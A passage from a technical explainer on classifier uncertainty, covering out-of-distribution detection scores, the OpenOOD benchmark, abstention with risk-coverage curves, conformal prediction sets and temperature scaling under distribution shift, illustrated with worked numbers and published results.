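Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested a 50-layer ResNet trained on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Average AUROC over five OOD sets rose from 76.0% with the MSP to 85.8% with the maximum logit. About half of that gain came from one set of computer-generated blobs. On photographs of new kinds of scene, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%. With an ImageNet network, the maximum logit was better at detecting textures (87% against 80%) but worse at detecting one type of random noise (79% against 89%). On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easier to tell apart,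 the two methods had almost equal AUROCs, at 90.2% and 90.1%.

The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can assign several labels to one image. These classifiers compute a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so they have no softmax. On one dataset of everyday scenes, adding a softmax to such a classifier to compute the MSP lowered AUROC by 19.6 percentage points.

### The energy score

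Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits:

E(x) = −T · log[exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)]

At T = 1, the energy is −4.17 for logits of 4, 2 and 1, and −14.17 for logits of 14, 12 and 11. Low energy indicates a familiar input, so a detector flags inputs whose energy is above a threshold.

Taking the logarithm of the MSP at T = 1 turns the division in the softmax into a subtraction:

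log MSP = maximum logit − log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)] = maximum logit + energy

For the logits 4, 2 and 1 this gives 4 − 4.17 = −0.17, the logarithm of 0.84. Familiar images tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so in the MSP the two terms partly cancel. Liu, Owens and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 network that gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

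By the same identity, negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by −log MSP. This gap is near zero for a confident prediction and at most 6.9 with 1,000 classes. The two scores differ most on ambiguous inputs. Raising the logits 4, 2 and 1 to 4, 4 and 4 lowers the MSP from 0.84 to 0.33 and leaves the maximum logit unchanged, but it raises negative energy from 4.17 to 5.10. An input with several high logits therefore looks more familiar under the energy score.

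For a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 across six OOD sets to 33.0%, from 51.0% with MSP. Average AUROC rose much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% but AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, so energy was better at the FPR95 threshold but worse overall across thresholds.

### When the level of the logits is informative

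Liu, Owens and colleagues explain why training should lower the energy of familiar inputs. Each training step raises the true class's logit and lowers the others. The true class usually contributes most to the sum of exponentials, so the sum grows and the energy falls. An unfamiliar input that lacks the features of every class may produce only small logits, which leaves its energy high.

The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. Two networks could therefore assign the same probabilities to every input but low energy to completely different inputs. The level is informative only when the architecture and the course of training happen to link it to how familiar an input is.

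This weakens the claim by Liu, Owens and colleagues that energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". The claim holds if exp(−E(x)) is proportional to that density, which ordinary classifier training does not ensure. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection* assumes that the hidden features of each class follow a bell curve, derives the score that matches the true likelihood under that assumption, and proves that earlier scores can fall short of it. The derived score uses these hidden features, and its FPR95 was about 17 percentage points lower than energy's with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.

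### Using the other classes

Two later scores use more of the output than the MSP does, but neither uses the overall level. Generalized entropy, or GEN, comes from Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, and needs only the probabilities. With the classes sorted from most to least probable, the score is

GEN = −[p₁^γ(1 − p₁)^γ + … + p_M^γ(1 − p_M)^γ],

where γ is 0.1 and M is a tenth of the number of classes. The small exponent makes the score very sensitive to slight doubts. A class with a probability of 0.001 contributes 0.50 to the sum, compared with 0.87 for a class with a probability of 0.5. In ordinary entropy the two contributions are 0.007 and 0.35. The cut-off at M is necessary because hundreds of tiny, mostly random probabilities would otherwise dominate the sum.

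Liu, Lochman and Zach compared the scores on six ImageNet networks and four OOD sets. The average AUROC was 85.7% for GEN, 83.1% for entropy, 82.0% for ODIN, 81.9% for the maximum logit, 81.6% for the MSP and 80.1% for energy. Energy did worse than the MSP with one ResNet (71.3% against 78.0%) but better with a vision transformer (94.9% against 89.3%). GEN's lead is partly a result of tuning, since its two settings were informed by results on the same test sets. On two further OOD sets, it beat the other post-hoc scores by only about one point.

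*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduces LogitGap, the maximum logit minus the average of the next-highest logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 it is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and adding 10 to every logit doesn't change it. If the average covers all the other classes, LogitGap is the same average gap that determines the softmax ranking at a very high temperature, so it ranks inputs almost exactly as ODIN would without its change to the input. LogitGap differs by leaving out the lowest logits, which overlap heavily between familiar and OOD images. Liang, Hou and colleagues keep the top 20% of classes by default, but they can also choose the number using at most 100 familiar images and artificial outliers made from them.

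With CLIP classifying ImageNet, LogitGap had an average AUROC of 79.2% over three OOD sets, compared with 77.2% for the MSP, 77.0% for the maximum logit and 74.8% for energy. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, also combine the maximum logit with some of the other high logits. They report an FPR95 on ImageNet 6.73% lower than with the maximum logit alone.

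### The OpenOOD benchmark

Comparing scores across papers is difficult because each paper tends to choose its own networks and OOD images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, set up a common test for about 40 detection methods, with four collections of familiar images:

| Familiar images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
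| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is the full set of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO contains 5,879 hand-picked images. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 2,000 images from the OOD sets for CIFAR because those images showed CIFAR classes. They also left out the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images used in the first ODIN experiments, because visible artefacts make them too easy to detect. Methods that need tuning are tuned on OOD images from classes that do not appear in the test.

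For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues separated near-OOD from far-OOD images by their content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD sets partly by definition.

These are the AUROCs, in percent, for scores based on outputs. "Scaled MSP" is the MSP after fitting a temperature for calibration:

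| Test | MSP | Scaled MSP | ODIN | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03 | 88.09 | 82.87 | 87.52 | 87.58 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.27 | 80.90 | 79.90 | 81.05 | 80.91 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.34 | 83.69 | 80.27 | 82.90 | 82.50 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.02 | 77.14 | 74.75 | 76.46 | 75.89 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73 | 90.97 | 87.96 | 91.10 | 91.21 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.13 | 90.82 | 91.71 | 91.11 | 90.86 |
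| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.23 | 87.56 | 89.47 | 89.57 | 89.47 |

On CIFAR-100's far-OOD images, the MSP scored 77.76%, ODIN 79.28% and energy 79.77%. ODIN was worse than the MSP on all four near-OOD tests but better on three of the four far-OOD tests. Energy beat the MSP on every far-OOD test, by more than four points on ImageNet-1K, but the two were within a point of each other on every near-OOD test. An ordinary calibration temperature improved the MSP on all eight tests and gave the best result in the table on three of the four near-OOD tests.

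Small differences in AUROC can hide large ones at a particular threshold. In OpenOOD, the OOD images are the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. Using OpenOOD's six OOD sets for CIFAR-10, Liang, Hou and colleagues report these averages, in percent:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 (OpenOOD's version) |
|---|---|---|
| LogitGap | 90.6 | 34.9 |
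| GEN | 90.3 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 90.0 | 48.3 |
| Maximum logit | 89.9 | 48.2 |
| MSP | 89.8 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 86.3 | 63.8 |

Energy and the MSP have nearly the same AUROC, but energy produces many more false alarms at this threshold. This need not contradict the 2020 result, in which energy had a much lower FPR95 than the MSP. The 2020 threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, whereas this one catches nearly all OOD images, and a score can do well at the first and badly at the second. The networks and some of the OOD sets also differed. LogitGap's lead in the table is less certain than it looks, because the results for the MSP, ODIN, maximum logit and energy match OpenOOD's for an 18-layer ResNet, although the paper describes a 50-layer one.

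OpenOOD also has a harder "full-spectrum" test, which adds blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of ImageNet's own classes to the familiar images. A detector should accept these added pictures, but most detectors flag many of them. On ImageNet-1K, the MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD ones.

### Why the ranking changes

In January 2026, OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), still used version 1.5, and *AOE* (2026) used the same version to test a new training method. No output-based score has been consistently best in recent results. In one test in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), energy had an average AUROC of 88.0% over five OOD sets, compared with 86.1% for the MSP. In another test, energy scored 57.4% and the MSP scored 80.3%. *MARVEL* (2026) compared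 scores on three sets of medical images, using networks trained with its own method. The MSP scored between 85% and 92%, and energy was two to seven points lower on each set.

Part of the reason is that OOD images can be unusual in different ways. *No True State-of-the-Art* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two artificial datasets of points on a plane. A linear classifier becomes more confident as points get further from the boundary between its classes. In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from both the boundary and the training points, so the classifier is more confident about them than about any familiar point. The MSP's AUROC is 0%, while a score based on distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the second dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and to a few stray training points. The MSP gets 100% there, and the distance score gets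 32.5%.

In tests on real images, no method beat another on all 16 pairs of familiar and OOD datasets. A distance-based method that uses hidden features beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the network was trained on the full training set, but on only three when it was trained on a tenth of it.

The ranking also depends on which images a benchmark counts as OOD. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a scene classifier that labels ImageNet's "alp" photographs as "mountain". A test that treats all of ImageNet as OOD would penalize a detector for accepting this sensible answer. They therefore sorted ImageNet's classes by how close in meaning they are to the scene categories, and found that detectors' measured performance depended on the sorting method.

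Training also affects the ranking. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applies OpenOOD's procedure to 56 ImageNet networks trained in different ways, and warns that detectors' default settings usually suit only a standard training recipe. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) builds near-OOD and far-OOD tests from medical images. The familiar data might be tissue samples prepared with one stain, and the far-OOD data might be cells prepared with another.

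Scores built on hidden features can do much better than output-based scores, but their results vary more. In OpenOOD, KNN, which measures the distance from an image's features to those of the nearest training images, scored higher than the MSP on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images (90.6% against 88.0%) but lower on ImageNet-1K's (71.1% against 76.0%). ASH, which alters the network's inner activity before computing a score, had the best post-hoc results on ImageNet-1K, with 78.2% for near-OOD and 95.7% for far-OOD images. It scored only 75.3% and 78.5% on CIFAR-10, and did much worse with vision transformers than with a ResNet. *CORE* (2026) traces KNN's failures to the large number of features, which can make a few training images the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate share of inputs, so that OOD images seem close to familiar ones. In its tests, output-based scores were the most consistent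 across architectures, although they miss any OOD image that produces confident logits. Output-based scores also need no training data, whereas KNN has to store the features of training images.

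## Abstention and prediction sets

When a classifier's confidence is low, the user can withhold its answer and pass the case to a person. Alternatively, the user can replace the single answer with a set of classes chosen to include the true one at a fixed rate, such as 90%.

### Coverage and selective risk

A classifier that can abstain answers only when its score reaches a threshold, such as the MSP threshold described earlier. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs, and we sort its answers from most to least confident. The fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong. Lowering the threshold accepts more of them:

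| Answers accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Risk usually rises with coverage, but it can fall, as it does here between five and seven answers. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of an 18-layer ResNet that misclassifies about 5% of CIFAR-10 images. If it answers only the 80% it is most confident about, its error rate on those images is about 0.5%.

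The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the example, averaging over the ten possible cut-offs gives 0.128. It would be 0.065 if the three wrong answers were ranked last, and would average 0.300 if the order were random. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, rescale the area so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random one scores 1, which gives the example a score of 0.27.

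Without this rescaling, the area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict share prices. The first is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. The second is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The first has the smaller area (0.05 against 0.23), but only the second lets an investor avoid every mistake. Jaeger and colleagues still recommend the area as the main measure, because users want few undetected errors, and the number of undetected errors depends on both accuracy and ranking.

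A user with a fixed requirement can read the relevant point off the curve. In Cattelan and Silva's comparison of three ImageNet networks, one vision transformer could keep its error rate at 2% while answering 62% of images, and another while answering 36%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network more accurate than the second transformer, could not get its error rate below 5% at any coverage.

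### When to answer

In 1970, C. K. Chow gave a rule for abstaining based on costs. Suppose an error costs L, abstaining costs c, and the answer is right with probability p. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so the classifier should answer if

(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

If a mistake costs $100 and referring the case to a person costs $10, the classifier should answer when p is above 0.9.

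The rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, so it can fail if the probability is wrong. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, 60 had a confidence of 0.95, but only 51 of those were right. The rule accepts all 60, and the nine mistakes cost $900, whereas referring all 60 cases would have cost $600. Recalibration lowers their confidence to 0.85, so the rule refers them.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only when the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, it is enough to know whether the probability exceeds 0.8, rather than its exact value.

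If some mistakes are worse than others, the rule must also use the probabilities of the other classes. Suppose a scan has a 95% chance of showing a benign growth and a 5% chance of showing a cancer, and missing a cancer costs $1,000. Answering "benign" has an expected cost of $50, so a $10 referral is better despite the high confidence.

It can be hard to assign costs to errors and abstentions, especially when errors harm patients and referrals take up doctors' time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) study two alternatives in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. A user can set a maximum selective risk and answer as many inputs as possible, or set a minimum coverage and minimize that risk. They prove that, in both of these cases and when costs are given, the best strategy is to answer when the expected loss is below a cut-off and abstain when it is above.

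When inputs fall exactly at the cut-off, the user may have to choose at random which predictions to accept. To accept 80 of the 100 predictions above, the user would take all 60 at the higher confidence and a random 20 of the 40 at the lower one.

Unlike Chow's rule, abstaining to meet a fixed coverage or a maximum risk requires only a score that ranks predictions well (see the first section). Jaeger and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with a score from an auxiliary network and a maximum error rate of 15%. They chose cut-offs using a procedure that accounts for chance variation in the labelled sample. On new images from the same source, the error rate exceeded 15% by a negligible amount at most, even though the score was uncalibrated. On corrupted images, the error rate began to exceed the limit.

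### Better calibration can come with worse ranking

Some training methods improve calibration but make errors harder to detect. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Mixup lowered the network's ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 90.8% to 86.9%. Label smoothing lowered AUROC to 81.9%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, lowered ECE to 1.60% and left AUROC almost unchanged at 90.7%.

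Mixup and label smoothing corrected overconfidence partly by making the network less confident when it was right. With label smoothing, the confidences of right and wrong answers overlapped more. Mixup did less harm in some other networks, and the harm depended on the confidence threshold. At the threshold that accepts 95% of right answers, the ResNet trained with mixup accepted 41% of wrong answers, compared with 45% for the ordinary ResNet.

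Temperature scaling has a weaker effect on ranking, since it can reorder inputs only when they differ in how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Zhu and colleagues found that it made error detection slightly worse, and that even a temperature fitted on the test set barely helped. In Kalita and Singh's 2026 comparison, it did not change the MSP's average AUROC.

Galil and colleagues, by contrast, found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of 523 ImageNet classifiers. AUROC tended to rise in networks with a fitted temperature below 1 and fall in those with a temperature above 1. This probably explains much of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues, who studied overconfident networks, which need temperatures above 1.

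Across all 523 classifiers, those with lower ECE tended to have higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of −0.44. But among the 28 models in the XCiT transformer family, the correlation was 0.76, so the better-calibrated models were usually worse at ranking.

Rounding can also damage the ranking of predictions by confidence. Jaeger and colleagues tested a vision transformer that classified 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, often with a confidence so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit numbers rounded it to exactly 1. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, which keep those confidences distinct. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax also reduces the rounding, so it can improve the ranking for purely numerical reasons.

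### Repairing a poor ranking

Cattelan and Silva looked for scores that would repair poor rankings such as EfficientNet-V2-XL's. Their best method subtracts the average logit μ from every logit, then divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of all the results:

score = (largest logit − μ) / [|z₁ − μ|ᵖ + … + |zₙ − μ|ᵖ]^(1/p)

For the cat photograph, with logits 4, 2 and 1, the average is 2.33 and the differences from it are 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. With p = 2, the denominator is 2.16 and the score is 1.67/2.16 = 0.77. Adding 10 to every logit or doubling them all doesn't change the score, because it depends only on their relative spacing. A larger p gives more weight to the logits furthest from the average, which reduces the influence of the many classes with logits near the average in a 1,000-class network. The user chooses p by minimizing the area under the risk-coverage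 curve on labelled examples. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 images were enough for nearly the best result.

These are the rescaled areas for two networks, where lower is better:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature fitted by NLL | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature fitted by the area | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Normalized maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

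With the new score, EfficientNet-V2-XL could answer 55% of images at a 2% error rate. Normalization substantially improved results for 58 of the 84 ImageNet classifiers that Cattelan and Silva tested. However, VGG16, an older convolutional network, already ranked its answers well, and normalization made its ranking worse. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend keeping the MSP when normalization shows no improvement on the labelled examples. Once each network's score was chosen this way, its area depended almost entirely on its accuracy, so the more accurate of two networks was nearly always better to use with abstention.

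They traced the poor rankings to underconfidence, where a network gives too much probability to very unlikely classes. A low temperature and a large p both reduce the influence of those classes. They suspect, but did not establish, that label smoothing and mixup cause the underconfidence, which fits the results of Zhu and colleagues. The improvements also carried over to a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs, on which a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 81% to 70%. The network could regain its original accuracy by answering only the 79% of images ranked most confident by the new score, compared with 76% using the MSP.

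### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses. It works with any trained classifier and does not need calibrated probabilities. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, describe the general procedure. With 99 calibration examples and an error rate of 10%, it goes as follows:

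1. Choose a score that is high when a class fits the input badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability of the class.
2. Compute the score of the true class for each of the 99 examples.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every class and return all classes whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.92, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.08. For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the set contains cat and dog. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would contain only cat.

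In general, with n calibration examples and an error rate α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here k is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. If we knew the new input's label, we could compute the score of its true class and add it to the 99 calibration scores, making 100. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

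The true class is in the set if its score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most 89 calibration scores are smaller, which puts the true class's score among the 90 smallest of the 100. The probability of this is 90/100, and ties can only raise it. The same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1) for any n, which is at least 1 − α and, without ties, less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

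Coverage here means the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the true class, not the share that the classifier answers. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's quality, so a poor classifier still achieves 90% coverage, but with larger sets.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. When the cut-off is fixed using one set of 99 calibration examples, the actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With 999 examples, the difference is typically about one point.

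Coverage can also vary greatly between kinds of input. If prediction sets have 90% coverage overall and always contain the true class for the easiest 80% of photographs, they contain it for only 50% of the rest, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In medical imaging, the overall figure could therefore overstate coverage for a patient whose scan is difficult to classify.

When inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input without further assumptions about the data, unless its prediction sets are uninformative. Intuitively, the calibration set almost never contains the exact input, so it provides no direct evidence about which classes are possible there. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explores weaker guarantees that lie between average coverage and coverage for each input. *Conditional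 predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) summarizes the impossibility result and reports that Barber and colleagues found even relaxed versions of the goal difficult.

The error rate is easier to guarantee within known groups. For example, a hospital can run the procedure separately for men and women, and the proof then applies within each group. But each group needs its own calibration examples, at least nine for a 10% error rate. With eight examples, k is 9 and there is no ninth smallest score, so the prediction set must include every class to keep the guarantee.

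Even when prediction sets contain the true class 90% of the time overall, sets with only one class may be right less often. Suppose 80 of 100 inputs receive large sets that all contain the true class, and the other 20 receive single-class sets, only 10 of which are right. Overall coverage is 90%, but a user who acts only on the single-class sets will be wrong half the time. Anyone who combines prediction sets with abstention therefore has to check the error rate on the answers they use.

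The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration examples, so it can fail if, for example, a hospital replaces its scanner after calibration. If a classifier's only classes are cat, dog and fox, no prediction set can contain the true class of a photograph of a horse.

### How temperature changes prediction sets

The method above, which scores each class as 1 minus its probability, is called the least ambiguous set-valued classifier (LAC). If the probabilities are exactly right, LAC gives the smallest possible sets on average, but its coverage can differ greatly between classes. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) are designed to give more even coverage. The APS score of a class is the total probability of that class and all more probable ones. For the cat photograph, the scores are 0.84 for cat, 0.96 for dog and 1 for fox. In effect, APS adds classes in order of probability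 until their total reaches the cut-off. A variant called RAPS penalizes classes far down the order to keep the sets smaller.

Dabah and Tirer compared the three methods before and after temperature scaling, with a target coverage of 90%. These are the average set sizes:

| Data and network | T | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
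| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 90% in every case, as expected from the theorem. An average set size below 1 means some sets were empty. The CIFAR-10 network is right 94.6% of the time, so LAC can return no class for some images and still reach 90% coverage.

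Temperature scaling made coverage more even across classes for APS and RAPS. Dabah and Tirer measured how far coverage was from 90% in the 5% of classes where it was furthest off. For APS, the average gap in these classes fell from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and from 16.0 to 13.8 on ImageNet. LAC's gaps showed no clear trend.

The increase in set size is surprising, because a higher temperature also lowers the APS cut-off. It happens because difficult images tend to determine the cut-off, and their probabilities are already spread out, so the temperature changes their totals less. Suppose the image that sets the cut-off has probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and its true class is the third. An easier image has probabilities of 0.92, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01:

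| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off (the difficult image's top three) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Easier image, top class | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Easier image, top two | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Easier image, top three | 0.99 | 0.93 |

For the easier image, one class is enough to reach the cut-off at T = 1. At T = 2, the cut-off is only 0.06 lower but the top probability is 0.25 lower, so the set needs three classes. Dabah and Tirer prove that the cut-off falls as the temperature rises above 1. Their argument that typical sets grow is less complete, because it assumes that the same image determines the cut-off at both temperatures and considers only small differences between images. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, sets grew for about a third of images and stayed the same size for about half.

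LAC is less sensitive to temperature because it depends on the order of individual probabilities across inputs and classes. With two classes, raising the temperature never changes this order, so LAC returns the same sets. With more classes, the order can change somewhat.

Dabah and Tirer therefore suggest applying two temperatures to the same logits, one for the probabilities shown to the user and another for the prediction sets. Lowering the second temperature makes APS and RAPS sets smaller, while raising it makes coverage more even across classes. The user can estimate both effects on the examples used to calibrate the probabilities. This keeps the conformal calibration set separate, which preserves the coverage guarantee.

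## Shifted and unfamiliar inputs

Temperature scaling, like conformal prediction, relies on new inputs resembling the calibration set. The fitted temperature matches a network's logit gaps to its accuracy on that set, and distribution shift can change both. In the hand-worked case from the section on temperature scaling, a two-class network had a logit gap of 3 on every input and was right 80% of the time, so it needed a temperature of 2.16. Suppose its camera lens gets dirty and its accuracy falls to 60%. Whether 2.16 still works depends on what happens to the gap:

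| Logit gap after the change | Confidence at T = 2.16 | Accuracy | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (unchanged) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 7.40 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 4.93 |
| 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The old temperature stays correct only if the gap shrinks to 0.88, which the fitting procedure does not ensure. The network is overconfident if the gap shrinks less than that and underconfident if it shrinks more.

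No temperature can make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy on inputs from a new class. If a classifier for cats, dogs and foxes receives a photograph of a horse, every answer is wrong, so its confidence should be zero, but the largest of three probabilities is always at least one third.

### Calibration on altered data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large test of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They fitted each temperature on ordinary held-out data and then measured calibration on altered data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. For a network that predicted clicks on online advertisements, they replaced some of the category codes in the data with random ones.

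They compared temperature scaling with two methods that need more than one run of a network. Dropout averages many runs with random units switched off, and the ensemble averages ten separately trained networks. These are the ECEs across the altered versions of each dataset:

| Data | | Unscaled | Temperature | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
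| | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

On images, temperature scaling improved calibration, but ECE still rose steeply as the distortions got stronger. A quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets had an ECE of 0.18 or more after scaling. The ensemble was much better calibrated on the worst cases. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more weights.

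On ad clicks, temperature scaling made both ECE and the Brier score worse. One possible reason is that the network, which saw its training data only once, was underconfident before scaling. The fitted temperature would then have been below 1, which raises confidence, but the network should be less confident when category codes are random.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that temperature scaling helped even less on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained a new last layer on each of four datasets. They fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset, then tested on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Scaling raised ECE slightly, from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite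 or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

The two studies may differ because of how well calibrated their networks were on ordinary images. ECE on clean satellite and aerial images was only about 0.04, so the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1 and changed the networks' confidence little. The fitted temperature for the 2019 CIFAR-10 network must have been above 1, because scaling raised the entropy of its outputs on photographs of house numbers. That temperature also offset some of the extra overconfidence on distorted images. Temperature scaling can therefore help under shift by accident, if the shift worsens the same error that the temperature was fitted to correct.

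Calibration on clean images also did little to predict which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again at the third cloud level, and the rank correlation was only 0.07. This figure is imprecise with so few encoders, but the correlation weakened with severity for all three kinds of distortion.

Abstention also failed on heavily distorted images. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain fell to zero as the distortions grew. The gain shrank partly because few answers were right. If only 15% are right, as at the highest cloud level, withholding 10% that are all wrong raises accuracy by only 1.7 points. But for some encoders, withholding answers lowered accuracy, which means the withheld answers were right more often than the rest.

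Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the last layer with a Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over functions instead of a single one. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. They simulated the clouds and did not fine-tune the encoders, so results could differ with real weather or fully trained networks.

### Recalibrating with labelled data

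The simplest remedy is to label some examples from the new setting and refit the temperature on them. These examples have to represent the new setting, including how common each class is.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a Polish safety classifier to give a separate probability for each of five kinds of harmful text, including crime and self-harm. Most of its training texts were statements, and they tested it on 520 prompts written as instructions. This shift made an early version underconfident on the self-harm prompts. It still ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but gave them an average probability of 0.27, compared with 0.81 for familiar self-harm texts.

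Corrections fitted on familiar texts raised the early version's average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.22. For the final version, the researchers fitted a temperature and a threshold for each category on 172 of the new prompts, which raised F1 on the other 348 from 0.49 to 0.70.

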